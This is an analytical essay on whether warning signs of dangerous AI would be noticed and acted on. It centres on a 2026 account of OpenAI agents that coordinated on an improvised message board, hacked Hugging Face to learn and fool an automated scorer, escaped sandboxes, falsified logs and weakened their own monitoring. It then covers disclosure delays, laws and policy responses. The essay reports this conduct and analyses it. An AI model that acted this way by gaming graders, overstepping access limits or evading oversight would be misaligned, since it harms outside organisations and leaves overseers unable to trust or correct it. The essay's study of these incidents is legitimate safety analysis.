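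The explanation about leaders is the most revealing, because the responders of 27 June had already recorded the message board. K can therefore differ between two people in the same company. Some OpenAI employees saw the board in May, but nobody with both the authority and the inclination to stop everything understood it until July.

OpenAI also claims that its newer monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. If the response took a day, W would be barely positive. Under the new rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, which would leave most of that day to spare. The claim about monitoring is plausible but untested, because OpenAI tuned the monitoring after it knew what to look for.

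### Four days in July

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Three investigators spent six days at the company. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the new message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

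OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. They assigned one another parts of the work and set rules to avoid interfering with shared equipment. Some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the others.

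The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained the answer improperly. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary published under the same title as the investigators' report, states that within four hours agents had a universal way to generate the answers. OpenAI instead describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were after the test's materials and reference answers, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

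Some 700 agents broke into a company to defeat a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain. An agent could have passed by submitting the answer.

The investigators' account of the motive rests on better evidence than the others, because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The motive also matters for warning, because stealing answers is a familiar kind of overstepping, while studying an examiner in order to mislead it is closer to the behaviour that would make later warnings disappear.

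The pace also increased. Agents took 18 days to get from the failed attempt of 8 May to the open internet. Once they could run a command on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator-level access to several groups of the company's machines. Anyone who waited for the first sign of trouble at Hugging Face itself would have had to respond within those 13 hours to prevent this.

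OpenAI did not end the attack. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It learned of its own role on 19 July, eight days after the breach began, from an alert about the agents' intrusion into its systems. The agents had read 956 secrets stored there, which Axios reports included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

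The investigation's data came almost entirely from 7 to 13 July, so the investigators did not check the events of May and June. The records were too long for the three investigators to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Sol was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators noticed that it judged the agents' conduct too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also agreed not to cover whether the misbehaviour was part of a broader pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances.

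### Signs that were also causes

Some of the overstepping at OpenAI happened during training, so it could encourage later overstepping as well as warn of it. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, and in several cases it rewarded agents that had broken out of their task.

One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way into the place where the original was stored and copied it. Another had to set the time on a social media post, which the interface did not allow, so it took full control of its machine and changed the time directly. Training rewarded both agents. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model behind the July attack.

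That model had also trained during the weeks when the message board and the unintended internet access existed. If a team had stopped the run on 26 May, it would have heeded a warning and probably also removed some of the practice that made the events of July possible, though nobody can say how much.

Counting all unauthorised communication between agents would not have shown the problem growing. When OpenAI went back over the same training run, it found that the overall rate had stayed roughly level, while the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, had risen sharply.

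The kind of task that triggered the agents' behaviour was a better clue. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved in OpenAI's tests. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other, since (0.93/198) ÷ (0.07/700) ≈ 47.

The first incident in OpenAI's account, on 8 May, also began with an accidentally impossible task. Someone who had asked why that agent misbehaved might have predicted the same behaviour on a larger scale in a test that was full of impossible tasks and gave each agent days to work. Staff could also have planted impossible tasks in a well-isolated test to see which models gave up and which looked for a way out.

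### The same behaviour at other developers

Lapses at a single company could reflect its own habits, so cases at other companies matter. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had hacked real-world systems during testing before release. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) covers Anthropic's 30 July disclosure that its models had breached three real organisations in badly configured evaluations going back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

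At least one less serious unauthorised act at Anthropic may have preceded the Hugging Face break-in by about three months. OpenAI had no warning from it because Anthropic had not yet disclosed it.

On 27 June, OpenAI's responders saw a warning sign during a test and let the test continue. When the UK's AI Security Institute saw a comparable sign during a similar kind of test in July, it ended the test within the hour. The contrast suggests that an ambiguous warning sign leaves responders room to choose whether to stop. The institute may have had less to lose by stopping, since it was not trying to finish a product.

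Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had earlier documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report. After the July attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and look for the motives behind the worst ones. Similar behaviour in models from competing developers is roughly what one would expect from Hubinger's argument about similar systems. But the failures have been frequent and visible, the opposite of what he expected for deception.

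OpenAI's own list kept growing after July:

- In September, it disclosed six further cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, which CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* reported.
- On 20 September, an agent in a training run got out of its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.
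- In October, it disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that the company had rated two of them critical, yet had not discovered or disclosed them until months afterwards.
- Also in October, it disclosed that agents had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks. One later denied having done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).
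- On 18 November, it disclosed the agent that wrote scripts to copy outgoing email in secret but never ran them.

In July, OpenAI needed eight days to find out what its agents were doing. In September it needed only minutes, but detection alone did not stop the run, and two hours is a long time when agents have moved from one server to several groups of machines in thirteen hours.

### What the incident counts can show

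The largest count comes from a lawsuit that Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed against OpenAI on 16 November. He alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and reported only 27 of those cases publicly. No court has tested the allegations, and IBTimes UK points out that the figure does not mean 80 successful attacks. The cases California cites range from the Hugging Face break-in to agents reaching the internet during tests.

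A list like that treats very different events as equal. The attack by about 700 agents and a single agent's visit to a forbidden website might each count once. The number of known incidents also depends on how hard people look. After July, OpenAI reviewed the records of millions of runs with better methods and knew what to search for, so some of the increase must come from the search. Nobody outside the company could tell from the totals whether its agents were behaving worse or it was running more of them.

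Rates would help, but calculating them requires the number of runs, which companies keep secret. METR's investigators could publish only that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents in early July. About 6% of the agents joined the message board if OpenAI launched 20,000, but only 2% did if it launched 60,000. If developers published these rates for each model, outsiders could compare them from one release to the next.

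The large number of incidents also makes each one harder to act on. Suppose that 80 of them fell in the 210 days between 20 April, when an agent first wrote to the store, and the day of the lawsuit. If OpenAI had halted all testing for a day after each one, it would have lost up to 38% of its testing time. Most of those incidents did not lead to anything like the break-in, so an engineer who wanted to carry on would usually have been right that the immediate danger was low. That does not excuse the decision of 27 June, because by then agents had already used the store to move through the network.

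### Lesser acts did come first

The order of events on record supports those who expect advance warning. The agents at OpenAI first failed to get out, then left notes, reached the internet and took over an internal system before attacking another company. Staff noticed trouble at least three times in that period. Other developers' agents overstepped in similar ways during the same spring and summer.

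This is also good evidence against one version of the argument for no warning, in which weak systems either do nothing or fail in ways that make people laugh. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Staff saw the earlier signs, and their main failure was in interpreting them.

Hindsight makes this reading look somewhat stronger than it is. After any accident, investigators can find events that seem to lead up to it, and they have less reason to search the histories of runs that ended well. Only one sequence in the 2026 record has a detailed published timeline. An equally deep investigation of Anthropic's breaches could establish whether they also followed weeks of smaller trouble.

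Even people close to the subject found the signs hard to read. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the METR investigators, admits that she had seen press reports of agents leaving notes for one another but assumed the reports had garbled something innocent. She had also expected a few agents, or the offshoots of one agent, but there were 1,200 separate ones. If an expert in AI risk can discount an accurate report because it sounds too strange, an official with less background will probably do so more often.

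### Agents that were hiding very little

Those who expect no clear warning reply that this record comes from the wrong kind of system. The 2026 agents were trying to pass the test in front of them. They had little reason to wait, because their runs would end within days. They also wrote out their plans in text that humans could read. A system planning a treacherous turn would avoid every step that exposed these agents.

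The evidence on whether agents hide their unauthorised acts is mixed. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% falsified the record of some command. In the reasoning the investigators examined, the agents' aim was always to trick the automated scorer. Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and that a typical example of the worst cases was a harmful code change with a misleading description.

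Whether the agents meant to fool the scorer or a person matters less than it may seem, because both would read the same record. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the findings of the investigators, Wijk and colleagues, who found falsified entries in the records OpenAI had given them, although all the examples they caught were small and obvious tests.

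Cotra is the most pessimistic. She thinks the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky and could easily have done better if they had concentrated on human investigators. She also thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. Within another six months, she expects, leading agents will probably be able to keep a hidden group of agents running inside an AI company. Such a group could cover its tracks, so she doubts that people will get another warning this clear.

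Her "more than half" is a judgement, since nobody can measure the distance. One reader of her essay could not see how agents would seize power in six months. Another took her to mean only that the hidden group would be possible by then, with a takeover coming later if at all. A third suggested that the agents might simply be trying very hard to finish their tasks, and might be using secrecy and manipulation of the scorer to do so.

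That last suggestion deserves more weight than it received. If concealment grows out of ordinary task-seeking, it should appear in small and clumsy forms before skilful ones. The later cases at OpenAI fit this fairly well, since an agent that denies weakening a monitor, or writes secret scripts and leaves them unused, is doing a poor job of hiding something. Wijk and colleagues made a similar argument about the July records. The tampering they saw was far from the kind that erases its own traces, so if agents had been attempting that kind, they would have expected to find some cases in between, and they found none.

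The argument is weaker for a system that could plan an entire deception before trying any of it, because it would not need to practise where people could see. The argument also depends on people catching the clumsy attempts. OpenAI took months to discover or disclose two incidents it rated critical, and METR's investigators learned of the falsified records only on the second-to-last day of their work.

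## Whether people outside the laboratories would learn in time

On 26 August 2026, 46 days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI published its full account of the signs its staff had seen in May. Counting from the first day of the break-in, an outsider has W = 0 − 46 − R, which is negative however fast the response.

Part of the story came out a little sooner, though still after the break-in. OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the trouble had started in May, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

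### Models that stay inside the company

The model that did most of the damage in July was internal-only. OpenAI tested it and let a small number of staff use it, but never intended to release it. No customer could have noticed anything odd about it, and a pre-release test by outsiders would not have caught it either, because no release was planned.

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a model just before release can be too late. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before the public did. But a misaligned model could run copies of itself without permission inside the company, or tamper with the training of its successor, long before then.

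Companies seldom publish the date when a model first ran internally, so outsiders have to estimate how long it was in use before release. On 19 July, agents running on a model from the same family as GPT-6 Astra forged an administrator credential inside OpenAI. The company began releasing Astra on 3 September. Models of that family were therefore in use inside OpenAI at least six and a half weeks before customers got one, and probably longer, since 19 July is only the date of an incident. In July 2025, when an experimental OpenAI model reached gold-medal standard on the Mathematical Olympiad's questions, an OpenAI researcher said the company did not plan to release anything that good at mathematics for several months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later, in March 2023.

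If internal models follow METR's middle trend, in which time horizons double every 131 days, a gap of six and a half weeks would mean that the best internal model's time horizon is about 1.3 times as long as the best public model's. With a gap of seven months, it would be about three times as long. A government that estimated A from public models would be using old information in either case, though with the shorter gap the error would be smaller than METR's margin of error.

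LeCun's "smart AI police" depend on breakthroughs spreading quickly, so that defenders have systems about as good as the attacker's. The July model is some evidence for his view. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could already use. A Sol agent also reproduced one of the attack's methods for running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had trained the July model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and competitors can do the same. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* noted that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have all reported similar incidents.

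But it also noted that they reported them months later. Several companies seem to have gained the ability within the same year, while news of what it led to spread more slowly. The customer version of Sol also had safeguards against hacking that the attacking agents did not have, so Hugging Face's defenders could not have matched the attackers just by buying it. Even if LeCun is right about how fast methods spread, he may be wrong that the defenders will be ready.

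### How long the news took

The dates below come from the companies' accounts and press reports. An asterisk marks a case that the company acknowledged only after outsiders published it, and a dash marks a date missing from those accounts.

| Event | Date of the act | Developer knew | Public | Days from act to public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model uploads a file so that it can cite it | October 2025 | — | 16 September 2026 | 320–350 | OpenAI |
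| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki* | Spring 2026 | Before September | 4 September | At least 75 | Outside researchers |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | — | 30 July | 91–120 for the earliest | Anthropic |
| Signs before the Hugging Face break-in | 26 May and 27 June | About the same days | In full on 26 August | 92 and 60 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model spends a stranger's cryptocurrency | 26 June | September | Mid-October | About 110 | OpenAI |
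| Hugging Face break-in | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 21 July | 10 | Hugging Face (the intrusion), OpenAI (its own role) |
| OpenAI's automated grader tries to upload false reports | 6 October | — | By 16 October | 10 at most | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agent writes scripts to copy email | A few weeks before | — | 18 November | A few weeks | OpenAI |

OpenAI was quickest to disclose an incident when another company had been harmed. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company, which recognised two that it had already replaced after the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI told the public the next day. It deserves some credit, but Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on 16 July and was investigating, so OpenAI's part might well have come out anyway.

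The signs that had caused no harm took far longer to come out. OpenAI's responders did report the flaw in the package store to its maker, JFrog, one day after finding that agents had taken over the store. Security teams customarily tell vendors about flaws, but they had no similar custom for telling anyone that agents were looking for flaws in order to get out.

Delay can also occur before the developer knows about an incident. In the cryptocurrency case, which Forlini reported in October, OpenAI took between 67 and 96 days to discover the payment and then between 12 and 45 days to publish it. A strict publication rule would have removed only the smaller part of the delay. Most of the 19 cases that OpenAI had listed by then dated from May or June, before it improved its monitoring.

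The grader's false reports reached the public within ten days, but this is weak evidence that disclosure is getting faster, because the table can include only incidents that have already been published. If an agent did something in October that OpenAI will take six months to find and publish, the incident can't be added until April 2027. The table also leaves out whatever companies have never disclosed. If California is right that OpenAI lost control of its agents at least 80 times and had made only 27 of those cases public, at least 53 were still unpublished in mid-November.

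Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of autonomous agents without waiting for the developer to disclose it. A wiki for German software developers had received about 20 edits in ten years before agents filled it with roughly 17,000 posts. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Agents that escape onto the public internet leave traces that outsiders may find, but if an agent stays inside its developer's network, only the developer can look for its traces.

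Affected governments do not always get a clear public account. In one case OpenAI disclosed in October, an agent got past a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. OpenAI did not name the site and did not immediately answer when Forlini asked which it was. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company has also admitted that its agents hacked an Australian government website.

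### Why companies wait

Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose not to disclose it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*, the company said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

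The first half of that explanation describes a real gap in the categories companies use. The second half is weaker, because repetition is informative. A message board in one package store might be a quirk of that store, but anyone who also knew about the wiki could have concluded that agents would set up a board wherever they could write, and started checking other sites.

Security is a better reason for delay. Publishing an unrepaired flaw would let criminals use it against anyone else running the same package store. That justifies withholding the technical details until the vendor has fixed the flaw, but not withholding the fact that agents had left their sandbox, which would have been of little use to an attacker.

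Investigations also take time, and an early account may be wrong. After its first notice about Hugging Face, OpenAI took 36 days to publish the full technical report, and in that time it examined thousands of agents' actions with outside help. But companies can evidently issue a short, provisional statement first and correct it later, as aviation investigators do with preliminary reports.

Companies may also avoid counting their failures because opponents can use the count against them, though companies are less likely to give this reason. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California's attorney general built part of his case on what he describes as OpenAI's own admissions, and that an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has found. If the developer that discloses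 the most is the first to face a lawsuit, others may decide to look less carefully for failures. This is an argument for requiring every developer to report on the same terms.

### OpenAI's disclosure system

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. In *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026), the company admits that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a possible case. The safety and alignment teams investigate what happened and whether it affected anyone outside, and then put the case on one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

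- Cases that need little further work, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days.
- Cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days.
- Complex cases, for instance where OpenAI may have to notify another company, with no fixed timetable.

The system's most useful feature is that it covers behaviour that did no harm. One of the first six cases was a model that, on 27 occasions during training, wrote notes telling its future self to feel no obligation to be subservient. Nobody outside the laboratory would have seen this, and there was no victim to complain.

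OpenAI's plan for reporting unexpected AI behavior sets no deadline for the gravest cases, where early warning matters most. The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the Hugging Face break-in would have been one of these cases. Setting a deadline for a short first notice, and letting the investigation follow at its own pace, would fix most of this problem.

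OpenAI's reporting system is also voluntary, so the company decides what to publish. It warned readers not to treat the cases as evidence of how often models misbehave. That is fair, since companies keep the number of runs secret and readers can't calculate a rate without it. OpenAI hopes other developers will adopt common standards, and it is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

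### What the laws require

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The duty applies once a company places a model on the market. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out that the model that did most of the work in the July incident never reached the market. The Act's preamble also exempts a developer's own model when it is used purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that the Act still covers the incident, because some of the agents ran on Sol, a model OpenAI was selling.

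The code of practice that accompanies the Act sets reporting deadlines that run from when the developer becomes aware of an incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* lists them as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and fifteen for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI's public notice came a day after it made the connection, which would have been well within these limits if the code had applied in July. The agents' activity on the wiki does not fit cleanly into any of the code's categories.

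California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, can cover unreleased models because it defines a frontier model by the computing power used in training. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, such as a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. The fourth occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if no harm results.

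New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators amended it to follow California's law closely, but developers must report an incident sooner, within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

| Law | A model that nobody has released | A sign that caused no harm | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Generally outside | Generally outside | 5 or 15 days for the cases above | AI Office and national authorities |
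| California SB 53 | Covered, if large enough | Only deception that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | Probably as in California | Probably as in California | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

The Hugging Face break-in killed and injured nobody, so California's law would probably cover it only through the clause on deception. Some agents did falsify records to mislead an automated scorer. The developer makes the first judgement about whether that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage. The May signs seem even less likely to be covered. OpenAI could therefore have kept quiet about both the message board and the internet access without clearly breaking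 any of these laws.

All of these reporting deadlines start when the developer finds out. A company that monitors its agents badly can take three months to notice an act and still report it on time. The laws shorten the delay between discovery and reporting, but in the cryptocurrency case the delay before discovery was longer.

Even when no incident has occurred, California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do so every three months unless they agree on another schedule with the state. This is the closest these laws come to routine monitoring, but officials see only the developer's own account of the risk, and the law exempts the summaries from public records requests. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says only that such assessments "may" take place throughout a model's life,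 including during development.

Officials with formal powers can struggle to find out more. California sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena on 30 September. According to the state's complaint, summarised by Infobae, the company replied with a 14-page letter about facts it had already disclosed and provided none of the requested documents. No court has ruled on this, and OpenAI maintains that it has engaged constructively. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to make companies publish agents' traces, the records of what engineers asked for and what the agents did. Traces would have let outsiders check the July account, but companies would first have to remove passwords and unrepaired flaws, which takes time and gives companies some control over what is published.

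### Evaluators inside the company

Independent evaluators who work inside a laboratory do not have to wait for its reports. Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same and give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Evaluator | What it will examine at OpenAI |
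|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls, and whether anyone would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests after training capture deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

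The arrangements are short. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month stay by six people, which would end in about March 2027. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Apollo's scope is well chosen, though, because it covers training, testing and internal use, the stages at which the agents overstepped in May, June and July. Apollo will also see some unreleased models.

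The outside assessors have much less access than an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

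In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks people should welcome the pilots but admit that they do not keep Altman's promise. He notes that OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the US government, and did not mention the promise. His view is reasonable, though a company might sensibly begin with a limited trial before letting outsiders read everything.

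The limits on conversation matter because knowledge of things like the message board tends to stay in chat messages and people's heads. The leaders responsible for incidents had not learned of the board by early July. An evaluator limited to the files for one agreed question could easily have missed it.

Evaluators also need to be able to tell others what they find. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The rule for information learned in conversation is stricter. If an engineer had told Apollo about the message board in May, Apollo could have published it only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from OpenAI. If OpenAI had declined to give one, Apollo could have reported the refusal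 and explained how it limited its conclusions.

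## Whether governments, companies and the public would act on a warning

OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in a "warning shot" for the company and "for the world", The Indian Express reported. Most of the details were public by the end of August 2026, so the following months tested how people respond to a known warning. Nobody doubted that AI agents had done the damage, and OpenAI had published much of the evidence itself, which in some ways made it easier to act. But the break-in killed nobody and barely affected daily life, so it could not provoke the kind of response that a disaster with victims might.

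### The responses up to December

The table separates statements from voluntary steps and from rules that the law would enforce.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Response | Kind | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of the US House | Bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models | Proposed law | Not passed |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some training | Voluntary step | Over |
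| 31 August | Anthropic | Announces that it has suspended some tests and training | Voluntary step | Lasted several weeks |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic | Essay calling for slower development | Statement, with one pledge | Rivals agreed in principle |
| 21 September | 22 political leaders | Declaration on control of AI | Statement | Open to more signatories |
| 25 September | US and China | Plan for talks and an incident channel | Statement of intent | Presidents met in November |
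| By 25 September | OpenAI | Second, wider pause | Voluntary step | No end date announced |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Press reports that it has shelved a new model | Voluntary step | No new release date announced |
| 29 September | White House and six companies | Accord on audits and internal controls | Voluntary step | First deadlines on 31 December |
| 16 October | US Super Intelligence Force | Tells companies to report incidents | Official demand | Work continuing |
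| 16 November | California | Sues OpenAI | Use of existing law | In court |
| By 4 December | Members of Congress | Three bills to test and block dangerous models | Proposed law | Not passed |

By 4 December, 136 days after OpenAI admitted its role, Congress had not passed any of the bills. Companies had acted within weeks, but they could reverse their strongest actions at any time.

### What the companies did

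OpenAI paused the reinforcement learning that was preparing its latest models for release for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

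A pause can extend the usable warning by at most its own length, and only if no rival reaches the dangerous point first. If time horizons double every 131 days, METR's middle estimate, they grow by about 8% in two weeks. The value of such a short pause therefore depends almost entirely on what the company fixes during it. Another agent got out of its sandbox 23 days after the large run restarted, so OpenAI's fixes were incomplete.

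The company's second response was stronger. It said it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

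This is the best example from 2026 of a company giving up something valuable because of a warning sign, before the model had harmed anyone outside the company. It also counts against the idea that each incident makes people care less about the next. Shelving a release protects customers, but the company can still run the model internally, and the model that did most of the damage in July was never meant for customers.

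Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, which one company can do alone. Sam Altman agreed that development should be paced, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right, but supporting a general slowdown commits a company to little unless someone can enforce it. Amodei had written earlier that much more significant action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", so his essay looks like a change of position in response to evidence. The Indian Express noted that the agreement between three habitual opponents also invited scepticism about their motives.

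### What governments did

Two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, House members unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). By mid-September, Congress had dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and some to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

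President Trump resisted slowing down, saying the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). Three days later he signed the White House Accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

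The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when officials met the companies again. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company was to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models. By 31 January 2027, each was to have minimum standards for its internal controls and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance. If the companies met the first deadline, the auditors would start about five months after the disclosure.

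A new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, told AI companies to report incidents. According to Stan (2026), it began work with a 120-day clock. If the clock started when Stan's article appeared on 16 October, it will run out in mid-February 2027.

The United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the talks would cover good practice in testing advanced models and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. With such a channel, K could come much earlier for a government whose rival has the failing system. At their November meeting, Trump and Xi Jinping also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. But VOA's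 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and that Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation".

The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September, citing systems that had got around testing safeguards and entered real computers without permission. The declaration asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation, and asks governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency,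 according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

Germany, Canada, Australia and the European Commission signed the declaration, but the United States, China, Britain and France did not, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out. The declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the countries that host the leading developers could ignore it.

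### The bills on the table

By December, three bills were detailed enough to compare. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

| Bill | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could limit how fast abilities grow, and makes developers liable for unintended acts |
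| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Requires government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | Sets no binding federal safety standards |

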